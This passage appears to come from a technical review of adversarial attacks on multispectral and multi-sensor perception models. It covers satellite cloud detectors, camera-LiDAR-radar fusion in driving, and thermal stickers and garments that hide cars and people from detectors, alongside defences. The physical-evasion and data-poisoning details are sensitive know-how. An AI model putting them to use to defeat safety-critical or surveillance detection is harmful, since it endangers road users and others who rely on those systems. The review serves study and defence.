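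They also tried smaller patterns. Four squares of 50 by 50 pixels cover the same total area as one of 100 by 100, but accuracy stayed at 0.87 when they were far apart and 0.62 when they were close together. Six such squares lowered accuracy to 0.63 at best. The attack apparently needed one large, unbroken surface.

### Three bands against thirteen

The researchers then changed the detector in three ways and computed a new pattern against each version. They kept the limits on paint and left out the concealment.

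| Detector | Bands | Accuracy with the pattern | Average confidence that the scene is cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Doubled in size with wider layers | 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Doubled in size with more layers | 3 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| All Sentinel-2 bands | 13 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Increasing the number of bands from three to 13 cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 4% of the 400 scenes. That difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between scenes. Model size doesn't explain it either, because doubling the model's size while keeping three bands helped much less. The 13-band model was slightly less accurate at ordinary cloud detection.

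Du and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because pushing all 13 bands in the right direction at once is harder. The theory makes it likely that the paints caused this difficulty. The pattern covered 3.8% of the image in every band, so the attacker controlled the same share of the input in both detectors. By the formula for partial control, adding bands should not have weakened an attacker free to choose any values, and the single-neuron estimate gives that attacker about twice the power. An attacker limited to mixing paints has far less choice, because 80 smooth reflectance curves provide a wide range of three-number combinations but only a narrow range of the possible 13-number ones.

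The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the researchers attacked the 13-band detector only with the paint limits in place. If an attacker who could set all 13 values freely succeeded 97% of the time, as happened with three bands, the protection would come from the limits of real materials. If that attacker also failed, the detector would have learned a more robust way to recognise clouds, and the paint limits would explain little of the protection.

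Which bands the designers added may also matter. Sentinel-2 has a band at about 1,375 nanometres for detecting thin, high cloud. Water vapour absorbs nearly all the light that the ground reflects at that wavelength, so no paint on the ground can look bright to the satellite in that band. A detector that came to depend on this band would be hard to fool from the ground, even if it had only four bands in total.

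The result also comes from only one task and one family of small networks. The simulation assumes that the spectra of mixed paints simply average, which is only roughly true of real paint. Nobody built the pattern. Each pixel covers 20 metres of ground, so the square would measure two kilometres on each side. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms are larger, but they could not afford to build such a surface on an academic budget, and they had no satellite whose observations they could schedule. The attack therefore needs an enormous object even against three bands, and the 13-band result suggests that one made from these paints would probably fail against 13.

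### When the attacker may write any value

The result reverses when the attacker does not have to use real materials. *Integrated Learning and Feature Selection for Deep Neural Networks in Multispectral Images* (Ortiz, Granados and colleagues, 2018) studied segmentation models, which assign every pixel of a satellite image to a class such as building, road or crops. The images came from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, and had 16 bands from visible light to short-wave infrared. The researchers trained the same network on different sets of bands, including the three colour bands alone and all 16 together.

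The researchers attacked each model with four standard digital methods that use full knowledge of its weights. The methods could change any value in any band by up to a fixed limit, which ranged from 2 to 32. Because the models differed in accuracy before the attacks, the researchers divided each model's score on attacked images by its score on clean ones. A ratio of 1 would mean the attack had no effect.

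Models with more bands had lower ratios under all four methods, so they were easier to fool. This fits the theoretical argument that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. The limit applied to each value separately, and an attacker can change more than five times as many values in a 16-band image as in a colour image of the same size.

Nothing restricted these changes to spectra that real materials can have. Ortiz and colleagues found that, as a result, the average spectrum of pixels showing standing water moved further from the spectrum of water as the limit rose.

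#### Changing only the visible bands

In another experiment, the team tried to approximate a physical attacker who can print colours but cannot control infrared. They computed changes to fool a model that read only colour images, inserted them into the three colour bands of multispectral images, and gave the altered images to a model that read visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands. They report that this attack failed.

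The failure supports the idea that infrared bands protect against a printed pattern, but this support is weaker because the changes were computed on a different model. An attacker who knew the larger model could have computed visible changes against it, as Du and colleagues did for each of their detectors. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of lacking control over infrared from the effect of imperfect transfer between models.

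Ortiz and colleagues also argue that an attacker would have to alter an object's temperature to change its appearance in near infrared. At the wavelengths in their images, however, the attacker would need the right paint or fabric instead.

#### Choosing a few bands during training

The paper was mainly about a training method in which the network gradually selects the most useful bands. Models that ended up using only a few bands labelled clean images more accurately than models that used every band, and they were generally more robust to the digital attacks.

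One comparison complicates the conclusion that fewer bands are safer. A new model trained from scratch on the three bands that the method had selected was less robust than the model that had selected them. Both models ended up using the same three bands, so the number of bands cannot explain the difference. Part of the protection must have come from training on inputs that kept changing.

### A check for impossible band values

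An attacker who writes values freely may produce combinations that no ordinary surface shows, and a defender can look for them. Ortiz, Fuentes and colleagues, in *On the Defense Against Adversarial Examples Beyond the Visible Spectrum*, built such a check from two short-wave infrared bands, one at 1,550–1,590 nanometres and the other at 1,710–1,750. For each pixel they calculated

wetness index = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

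where a and b are the readings in the two bands. The index indicates soil moisture, and it varies little between the objects in a normal scene. If both bands read 100, it is zero. A digital attack that raises one band by 4 and lowers the other by 4 moves it to 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04. The attack pushes different pixels in different directions, so an image of the index shows disturbances that are invisible in the original.

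The researchers trained a second network to recognise these disturbances. They trained it on examples from one attack method with a limit of 8, then tested it on four methods and five limits. It classified 83% to 95% of images correctly when the limit was 2, and 99% to 100% when it was 4 or more.

Ortiz and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to this check. An attacker who knew about it could move both bands together and leave the index almost unchanged. Many painted surfaces would also leave it almost unchanged, even without the attacker's effort, because most materials reflect similar amounts of light at two such close wavelengths. The check is therefore suited to catching tampered image files, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a physical pattern unless the pattern's material has an unusual index for the scene.

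### Hyperspectral models

Recent digital experiments do not show that models become steadily harder to fool as bands are added, even up to dozens or hundreds. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed attacks against one network and tried them on others that the attacker had not seen. They used three well-known scenes: the University of Houston, the University of Pavia in Italy, and Indian Pines, an area of farmland in Indiana.

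The table shows average accuracy across four unseen networks, calculated from the paper's results. Every attack came from the same source network and could change each value by up to 3% of the scale.

| Scene | Bands | No attack | Simple one-step attack | The team's strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 48 | 98.6% | 67.1% | 24.8% |
| Pavia | 103 | 99.9% | 51.0% | 22.7% |
| Indian Pines | 200 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 75.1% |

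Accuracy fell further on average in the Pavia scene than in the Houston scene under both attacks, although Liu and colleagues write that Pavia was harder to attack because it has more bands. Indian Pines, which has the most bands, resisted best, but its pixels are 20 metres wide, compared with about one metre in the other two scenes, and it shows crops and soils instead of a campus. Liu and colleagues attribute its resistance to the crops, whose spectra are so similar that different networks use different narrow wavelengths to tell them apart. An attack on one network therefore misses the wavelengths that another uses. A fair test of band number would use one scene and remove bands from it.

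#### Jagged spectra and smooth ones

A pixel's spectrum can help show whether a digital change could exist on a real object. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) plotted the spectra of individual pixels before and after an attack. The original curves were smooth, but the attacked ones zigzagged from band to band, a pattern few materials could produce.

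Much of the attacks' effect evidently survives averaging neighbouring bands, which would remove most of it if the attacks worked only through this sawtooth. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that averages over seven adjacent bands. At Pavia, it raised average accuracy under their strongest attack only from 22.7% to 30.5%. The filter also blurs useful detail, which may cause some of the remaining errors.

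However, a real surface would have to meet other conditions besides smoothness. An attacker would need a material for each altered spectrum and would have to place a different one on nearly every square metre of the scene. The attack changes the whole neighbourhood that the network examines, including ground that a physical attacker may not be able to reach.

#### Training on attacked spectra

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training on four scenes and limited the attacks to changes of 8 steps on a scale of 255, again about 3%. After standard adversarial training, a strong attack with 50 rounds of adjustment left accuracy at 34.2% for Houston, 75.3% for Pavia, 77.9% for Washington and 86.4% for Salinas, a farming area in California.

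Their own version gives more weight during training to rare classes and to classes with similar spectra, which raised these figures to between 52.0% and 89.9%. The same network labelled 94.9% of clean Houston images correctly, but only 31.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of even stronger attacks. The researchers could not run AutoAttack on Salinas because it needed too much memory.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training concentrated errors in a single class. At Pavia, the network mistook many kinds of surface, especially bare soil, for meadow. This pattern did not appear in two optical satellite datasets. They attribute the difference to the many correlated bands in hyperspectral images. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their classes and content.

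This training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel. A painted object makes large changes to a few pixels, often far more than 3% of the scale, and the results do not show whether the training would help against such an object. Some of the jagged spectra that the network learns to resist may also be impossible for a real object to produce.

#### Hiding from anomaly detectors

Some hyperspectral systems detect anomalies instead of learning classes. They flag any pixel whose spectrum stands out from its surroundings, such as one showing an aircraft parked on an airfield. In *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, Lin, Young and Benediktsson (2026) tried to hide objects from ten of these detectors in five scenes recorded from aircraft, with 64 to 205 bands. For each scene, they computed a single signal without relying on any particular detector and added it to the recorded image.

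They scored detectors by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was about 0.95 before the signal and fell by roughly 15% with it. On a university campus scene, one detector dropped from about 0.99 to 0.72, while another improved slightly. The best detectors on two urban scenes lost around 10%. Shifting the image by one pixel, to represent an error in the aircraft's estimated position, made little difference to the average loss.

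Lin and colleagues designed the signal to vary smoothly across the ground and between neighbouring bands, so that noise-removal software would not erase it. In that respect it resembles the spectra of real surfaces more than the sawtooth attacks do. They imagine transmitting it from a ground station, not painting it on a surface. The station would have to deliver a separate amount of radiation for each pixel and band. The basic mathematical formulation also lets the signal lower a reading, but a transmitter can only add radiation. The experiment shows a weakness in the detectors' methods but leaves open whether any physical device could exploit it.

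### Colour plus near infrared

Two studies from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compare models with and without a near-infrared band, but neither tests an object designed to fool a working model. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained segmentation models on satellite images of three American cities. One model used colour, one used near infrared, and two used both. Of those two, one used early fusion and the other used separate networks whose features were combined before the final stage. The researchers call the latter design late fusion, but it is mid fusion by the definitions used here.

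The researchers added simulated snow and haze at five levels of severity. The scores in the table measure how much the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | Clean images | Snow | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Near infrared only | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Both, stacked at the input | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Both, in separate networks | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

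Near infrared made almost no difference on clean images but helped considerably in bad weather. Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers built the simulation. They applied weaker corruption to the near-infrared band, which is physically reasonable because fresh snow reflects nearly all visible light but only about 60% of near infrared, and near infrared passes through haze more easily.

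However, a good score in snow is weak evidence that a model will resist adversarial patterns, because weather isn't designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. Like the single neuron, a model can withstand random noise and still fail under a change of the same size computed to mislead it.

#### Poisoned training data

The same study also tested data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the images a model learns from. The researchers altered 10% of the training images. In two versions of the attack, they added a black line or square to train the model to label trees as buildings whenever that shape appeared. In a third, they pasted foliage over buildings, so the model later labelled that foliage texture as a building wherever it appeared.

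The attacks succeeded on 89% to 94% of the relevant pixels, whatever bands the model used. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that extra bands improve accuracy but reduce robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because the attack success rate for models with both kinds of input was never more than 1.3 percentage points above the colour model's. The model with separate networks was slightly harder to fool than the colour model in the square attack, and so was the model with stacked inputs in the foliage attack.

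An attacker who poisons the training data can pick a trigger that is easy to make, because the model learns to respond to whatever trigger they choose. An attacker without access to the training data must instead find a pattern that exploits what the model has already learned, in every band it relies on. A near-infrared band could make that pattern much harder to find without making poisoning any harder.

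#### Which bands a model relies on

The laboratory's other study tests no physical attacks but is more useful for judging them. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) measured how much fused models depend on each input. They replaced the near-infrared band of each test image with that of another randomly chosen image and recorded how far accuracy fell, then did the same with the colour bands. A large drop means the model relies heavily on the swapped input.

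One set of models classified aircraft in overhead images by role, such as fighter or large transport. All of them were right in about 92% of cases, but the model with stacked inputs relied more on colour, while the one with separate networks relied more on near infrared. This may be because colour supplies three of the four stacked channels, whereas separate networks contribute equal numbers of features to the final decision.

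This explanation does not fit the segmentation models. Both relied more on colour than on near infrared, especially the one with separate networks. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one segmentation model of each design, so the difference between the designs may not be reliable. Tests with simulated noise, blur and weather also showed the greater reliance on colour. Corrupting the colour bands alone damaged segmentation nearly as much as corrupting all four bands, while corrupting near infrared alone did much less damage.

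An attacker's printed colours would have little influence on a model that depends mainly on near infrared. A model that depends mainly on colour might be almost as easy to fool as an ordinary colour model, despite its fourth band. Both could be equally accurate on clean images, so a designer would have to measure how much the trained model relies on each band to tell which kind it is.

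## Computer experiments that attack one sensor of several

A fused model trained only for accuracy often fails when one sensor is attacked, even if another is untouched. Researchers have tested this in models that combine a colour camera with a thermal camera, a laser scanner or a radar, by altering one sensor's recorded data and leaving the rest unchanged. Some fused models still do better than a single-sensor model under the same attack. Special training can restore much of the lost accuracy, most clearly when at least two other inputs are intact.

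### A colour camera and a thermal camera

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked MFNet, a segmentation model that combines colour and thermal images of city streets. The attacker knew the model's weights and could change every value in an image by up to a fixed limit. The table shows what share of its overlap score on clean images the model kept when the attack adjusted the image in several rounds.

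| Limit on each change (scale of 255) | Attack on colour only | Attack on thermal only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| 40 | 28.6% | 33.2% | 27.3% |

At the lowest figures, the model had practically stopped working. Under the strongest attack on both images, it correctly labelled 11.1% of the pixels in a class, averaged across nine classes. A model that labelled every pixel as background would get the same result, because it would get all of one class right and none of the other eight. Such a model would still keep about 27% of the clean score, because background fills most of each image.

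If 27% counts as zero, the model kept about 35% of its useful performance when the smallest attack hit colour, 38% when it hit thermal, and 11% when it hit both. The strongest attack on colour alone left about 2%, even though the thermal image was intact.

Even the smallest attack could probably have done more harm. A simpler attack that changes the colour image in a single step left 41.9% of the clean score, while the iterative attack left 52.8%. A well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one.

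Only one of the model's four channels is thermal. If the model weighted all four equally, then by the formula for partial control, an attack on the thermal channel would be much weaker than one on the colour channels. The two attacks had similar results, which suggests that the model relied on the thermal channel about as heavily as on the three colour channels together.

The MFNet results are compatible with the expectation, shared by Zhu and colleagues, that a pattern made for a colour camera rarely works on a thermal one. Yu and colleagues computed their attacks against the fused model and could change every pixel of an image, whereas a shirt designed against an ordinary colour detector is not fitted to the fused model and changes only part of the image.

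### A camera and a laser scanner

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Camera-LiDAR models are the most studied case of sensor fusion under attack, although LiDAR is not a spectral band in the sense used here.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that models combining camera and LiDAR data generally did better than single-sensor models when one sensor was attacked. They built versions of the detector YOLOv4 that used a camera, LiDAR or both, and tested them on 202 driving scenes. Before any attack, mean average precision (average precision averaged over object types) was 0.322 for the camera, 0.238 for LiDAR and 0.361 for early fusion. The researchers then attacked one sensor at a time, changing either its whole input or only the parts inside boxes around cars. The benefit of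 fusion was especially clear when the attacker could change the whole image, and early fusion also did much better than mid fusion in that case.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found little such benefit, even with three inputs. On KITTI, a standard set of driving scenes, they combined a colour image with two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one from a pair of cameras. An attack on any one input reduced average precision for cars from 93.5% to 14.3% or less, which was not significantly better than a single-sensor model under the same attack. Attack strength may explain the disagreement. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of about 6% of the scale, and Wang, Wu and colleagues observed that all their models did badly once changes to the whole image became large.

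#### Relying on one sensor and failing through the other

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues attacked AVOD, a detector that uses camera and LiDAR data to locate objects in three dimensions. By changing only the camera image, they hid 94.17% of vehicles and 97.11% of pedestrians and cyclists. A single patch computed to work on many vehicles hid 64.03% of them. Patches of random noise in the same positions hid none.

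This happened even though the model relied mainly on LiDAR. When the researchers paired the camera images of 600 scenes with LiDAR data from other scenes, the model placed its boxes where the LiDAR data indicated in 91% of cases. Swapping inputs, as in the near-infrared experiments described earlier, therefore measures how much an ordinary mismatched image affects the model, but does not set an upper limit on the effect of an image computed to mislead it.

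Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, tested six newer camera-LiDAR models and one that used only cameras. They attacked the camera because a printed patch is much cheaper than the equipment needed to manipulate LiDAR. Patches on a target object lowered the models' average confidence in it from 0.728 to 0.156. Two models were also vulnerable to patches on the background, such as the road. These patches reduced mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353.

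The models had different weak points. In one scene, a patch on the road made one fused model miss nearby cars and pedestrians but did not affect another. An attacker who does not know which model a vehicle uses would do better to put the patch on the object itself, because that worked against all seven models.

### A camera and a radar

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors and three models that estimate distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time and used no knowledge of the models. They blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways. For radar, they falsified distances, removed up to 70% of the points, or added up to half as many false points as there were original ones.

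Camera disturbances did far more harm than radar disturbances. The worst camera disturbances reduced both detectors' mean average precision by about a quarter and increased the distance models' errors to roughly three to five times their original size. The worst radar disturbances reduced the detectors' mean average precision by 4% and 8% and increased the distance errors by 13% to 21%.

The detectors' scores may understate the damage to the front camera's view, because Zhou and colleagues altered only that camera's images and the vehicles that recorded the data carried six cameras. Each detector's score stopped falling at nearly the same level under almost every kind of blur. The remaining score probably came largely from objects in the other five views.

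Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the models use radar. The detectors typically look for possible objects in the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. This protects them against false radar points that match no object in the image, but it also means that radar cannot recover a pedestrian the camera branch has missed.

However, Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked AVOD and found its LiDAR input even more vulnerable than its camera input, so cameras are not always the weaker sensor. The radar comparison is inexact because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to losing 70% of the radar points. The disturbances were also not computed to exploit the models' weaknesses, so a radar attack designed to do that might do more harm.

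### How one sensor outweighs another

One sensor can outweigh another inside a fused model, much as it can when a system averages two detectors' confidence scores. Suppose the model adds a contribution from the colour camera to one from the thermal camera and reports a person whenever the total is above zero. If the colour camera contributes +2 and the thermal camera +3, an attack that lowers the colour contribution to −4 makes the total −1, and the model misses the person. A confidence score cannot fall below zero, but these contributions have no lower limit, and the model does not compare them with each other.

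Ordinary training does little to correct this, because it uses recorded scenes in which both sensors observed the same objects and nobody had tampered with either. These scenes contain hardly any examples that could train the model to treat a strong contradiction between sensors as a reason for distrust.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analysed models that extract features from each input separately and combine them in a final weighted sum. They proved that an attack on sensor 1 alone cannot change the model's answer unless the change to its input is at least

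(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

Here ζ is a sensor's margin, which measures how clearly its features favour the right label over the nearest wrong one. The weight c is how much that margin influences the final decision, and β is a constant. The sensitivity τ is the maximum rate at which the margin can change with the input.

If β is 0 and both sensitivities are 1, a model that relies more on sensor 1, with weights of 3 and 1 and margins of 2 and 1, withstands any change smaller than 7/3 ≈ 2.3 to sensor 1 or smaller than 7 to sensor 2. A balanced model, with a weight of 2 and a margin of 2 for each sensor, withstands any change smaller than 4 to either. An attacker who can choose the sensor therefore needs a smaller change to fool the first model.

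Training for accuracy tends to produce the first kind of model. Once the model can label most of the training data from one input, it learns little more from the other, whose margin stays small. In experiments with video clips, Yang, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on the sound worked better than attacks on the picture, even after three kinds of training meant to make models robust. Their own method enlarges the weaker input's margin and then adjusts the weights. They report that it improved accuracy and robustness on three datasets.

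The formula also helps explain the results with AVOD. It multiplies weight by sensitivity, so a camera with a small weight can still be the weak point if its features change quickly when an attacker alters the image.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, can make fused models less accurate and less robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their models on attacks against one sensor, then attacked the retrained models with full knowledge of their new weights. Training the early-fusion model on attacks against the whole camera image reduced its score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200 and made it less robust to most camera attacks and to attacks on LiDAR.

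They describe this as overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. After such training, one mid-fusion model drew very large boxes that contained the cars but no longer showed where they ended. Training did less harm when the attacks were confined to the boxes around cars, which is closer to what a physical attacker can do.

Training on attacks against both sensors together worked better than training on attacks against one, but the gains were small and uneven. On KITTI, joint training lowered the early-fusion model's score on unattacked data from 0.478 to 0.424, or to 0.446 when the training used the confined attacks. The mid-fusion model was still less robust to camera attacks than before the training.

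Park and colleagues tested several ways to defend AVOD against an attacker who could change only the camera image. Training on images with simulated fog, snow and other distortions barely helped, since the hiding attack still succeeded in 92% of cases. Two methods designed for noise in one sensor reduced the rate to 87% and 80%, and adversarial training reduced it to 63%. These three methods also lowered precision on clean data.

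The weather training had a weak effect, which is a reason to be cautious about the larger literature on sensor faults. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), for example, adapts camera-LiDAR models to data corrupted by faults.

### Finding the sensor that disagrees

Yang, Lin and colleagues added a small network to their fused models to compare the features from three inputs. It estimates four probabilities, one for each input being corrupted and one for all three being sound. The model also combines the features in four ways, one using all three inputs and the others each leaving one out. The probabilities determine how much each combination counts. If the network estimates a 95% probability that the colour image is corrupted, the result comes almost entirely from the two depth maps.

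The researchers trained these added parts on clean data and on attacks against each input in turn. They left the feature-extraction networks unchanged, so on KITTI they trained only about 3.3% of the model's parameters.

They tested the defence on three tasks: detecting objects in driving scenes; recognising actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound; and judging whether film reviewers were positive or negative from video, voice and words. The table gives average precision for cars in the first task and accuracy in the other two, in per cent. The last column gives the result for a model trained without the attacked input, which is roughly the best to expect from ignoring that input.

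| Task | Attacked input | Standard fusion | With the defence | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| | Colour image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen actions | None | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| | Images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
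| Film reviews | None | 79.8 | 82.0 | – |
| | Voice | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Words | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The method outperformed the best earlier defences by 19.7 to 48.2 percentage points in object detection, 7.8 to 25.2 in action recognition and 1.6 to 6.7 in judging reviews. On clean data, it lost about three points in detecting cars and none in the other two tasks.

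The researchers computed the attacks with full knowledge of the defended model, so the attacker could adapt to the defense. But the attacks on images, sound and depth used only ten rounds of adjustment, and stronger attacks might do more damage. In the hyperspectral experiments, AutoAttack reduced accuracy well below what a 50-round attack had.

The method tolerates one corrupted input out of three, but in the driving task a physical attack might corrupt two at once. The colour image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras, so a printed object in front of the car would appear in both. The experiment altered one input at a time, and Yang, Lin and colleagues name physical attacks and attacks on several inputs as future work.

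### Why two sensors cannot settle a conflict

When one of three inputs is corrupted, the other two can outvote it, but two inputs that disagree leave no majority. If the thermal camera shows a person and the colour camera does not, an adversarial shirt may have hidden a real person from the colour detector, or a warm decoy may have created a false one in the thermal image. Both explanations fit the readings, so the disagreement does not identify the corrupted sensor.

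Zhou and colleagues suggest using earlier frames to decide which camera is wrong. If both cameras have tracked a pedestrian for two seconds and only the colour camera loses them, the colour camera is more likely to be wrong. They did not test this idea, and it would not help if the pedestrian wore an adversarial shirt from the moment they came into view, because there would be no earlier frames in which the cameras agreed.

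Knowing how the sensors work can help resolve some disagreements between them. A real car reflects laser pulses, so a detector can reject any car detected where LiDAR recorded nothing. Park and colleagues assumed this check was in place when they tried to create phantom objects through the camera. They still succeeded in 89.1% of attempts to create vehicles, by placing them where LiDAR had recorded something. Creating phantoms required more than four times as much change to the image as hiding real objects, so LiDAR made this attack harder but didn't prevent it.

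Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them, for example when only the thermal camera shows a pedestrian at night. A check that treats every such difference as suspicious would raise constant false alarms.

The results of Yang, Lin and colleagues support this concern. Their comparison network correctly identified clean data in 96.2% of cases on the driving task, where the three inputs carry largely the same information. It did so in only 66.8% of cases on the kitchen videos, where images, motion and sound carry more distinct information. Colour and thermal images also differ greatly, so they may be closer to the kitchen case. The independence that makes colour and thermal bands hard to attack together also makes them harder to check against each other.

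A vehicle could slow down whenever its sensors conflict, without deciding which one is wrong, but an attacker could then stop it by causing conflicts. Consistency checks also fail if the attacker makes the sensors agree on something false, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) did with a camera and LiDAR in simulation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists another current defence, which is to clean each sensor's data before fusion. This avoids having to identify which sensor is wrong, but it depends on how well the cleaning works on each sensor alone.

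### When both sensors are under attack

Some defences for infrared-visible systems assume that the attacker can alter both images. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *PAIF*, used one network to merge the infrared and visible images and a second to segment the result. They chose the merging network's components partly for their robustness and trained both networks on attacked images. They tested the system on MFNet's street scenes against an attack that used the weights of both networks but only five rounds of adjustment.

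When the attack could change each value by up to 4 steps out of 255, the special training raised the overlap score from 0.179 to 0.361. On clean images, it lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.518, but the loss varied widely by class. The score for people fell only from 0.724 to 0.712, while the score for bumps in the road fell from 0.572 to 0.312. An average can therefore understate a large loss in a rare class that matters to a vehicle.

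How the system merged the images also seemed to matter. Three other segmentation models processed the images in separate networks and merged their features. They scored between 0.118 and 0.186 under the same attack, even after standard adversarial training. Those models also differed from the team's system in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the merging method.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A2RNet*, likewise trained a merging network on image pairs in which both images had been attacked. They report that the merged images stayed clear and that later tasks such as segmentation still worked well. However, the attack was designed to degrade the merged image and ran for only three rounds. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian would target the final detector instead.

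#### A guarantee within a limit

A stronger attack may later defeat any of these defences. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer, however much the attacker knows. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input.

MMCert repeatedly draws a small random sample from each input, has the model label each draw, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has altered only a few elements, most draws will contain none of them. Let P be the probability that a draw misses every altered element. At worst, the attacker can change the label of the remaining share, 1 − P, from the winner to the runner-up. The guarantee therefore holds if the winner's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by at least

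2 × (1 − P)

In one test, a model recognised emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each draw contained 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker altered 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, the probability P that a draw contained no altered frames would be about 0.61, so the winning emotion would need a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips, while an earlier method designed for single inputs guaranteed none.

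With 10 altered frames of each kind, the guarantee fell to 0%. The required lead is then about 93 points, but the researchers used only 100 draws per clip. Because of statistical uncertainty, they could prove a lead of at most about 91 points, even if every draw gave the same label. More draws could extend the guarantee slightly but would require more computation.

The limit is much too small for a physical patch, since a sticker on a nearby car could cover thousands of pixels. In a second test, a model marked the drivable road in pairs of colour and depth images with 465,750 pixels each, using 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per draw. By the same formula, the guarantee can cover at most about 32 altered pixels in each image, because beyond that more than half of the draws would contain at least one altered pixel.

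Sampling fewer pixels would make the defence tolerate larger patches, but the model already uses only about 2% of the colour pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels. Wang, Fu and colleagues had to train their models on similarly thinned data because accuracy was otherwise low. They recommend sampling less data from the sensor that the attacker can alter more. If printed patterns are the main threat, that would mean using very little of the colour image, which in the extreme amounts to switching off the colour camera.

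## Physical trials against visible and thermal detectors

A thermal camera alone would defeat most printed patterns, but researchers have used physical objects to hide cars and people from thermal detectors. Several teams have also made patches and clothes that fool detectors using colour and thermal cameras at the same time. In the best-controlled of these two-band trials, every detector missed people in adversarial clothing most of the time. No trial compared similar detectors with one band and with two, so the evidence that a second band can fail is much stronger than the evidence on how much harder it makes an attack.

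### Hiding from a thermal camera

In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues attached stickers to a real car. The stickers had a much lower emissivity than the car's surface, so they looked cold in a thermal image. The researchers further trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on thermal images of American streets, then computed the stickers' shapes and positions to mislead it. The physical trial used two cars of the same model and covered various directions, distances and scenes.

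| Car | Missed in digital test | Missed in physical test |
|---|---|---|
| No stickers | 2.10% | 0.66% |
| Stickers with random shapes | 18.26% | 6.21% |
| Stickers with computed shapes | 96.31% | 91.49% |

The results with random stickers show that the material alone had little effect. In the digital tests, six other detectors missed the car with the computed stickers 73% to 96% of the time, but some of these detectors were unreliable even without the computed stickers. YOLOv3, for example, missed the unaltered car 25% of the time and the car with random stickers 50% of the time.

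Clothing is harder to control than a car body because it folds as its wearer moves. The thermal garment introduced earlier uses insulation to block body heat in places. Zhu, Huang and colleagues filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera, and took 6,000 images from 100 videos. The detector missed people in ordinary clothes in 7.12% of cases indoors and 8.38% outdoors. The garment's success rates were 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Corrected for the baseline misses, it hid about 79% of the people the detector would otherwise have found indoors and 75% outdoors.

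At five metres, the garment succeeded more than 77% of the time from every direction. Its success rate stayed above 78% from three to eight metres, then dropped quickly because the pattern became too small in the image. Fog made little difference, but when standing volunteers crossed their arms over the pattern, the rate fell from 81% to 61%. The researchers note that the thermal pattern fades in weather above about 30 °C because the outside of the insulation gets nearly as warm as the body.

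Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect in their earlier research, presumably because a uniformly cool figure still has the outline of a person. Misleading the detector depends on how warm and cool areas are arranged.

Passive materials like these can show only a few levels of brightness in a thermal image. *AdvDisplay* (2025), by Li, Wan and colleagues, describes a powered panel whose elements heat or cool under electronic control. Its user can change the pattern without making a new object, but has to carry a power source.

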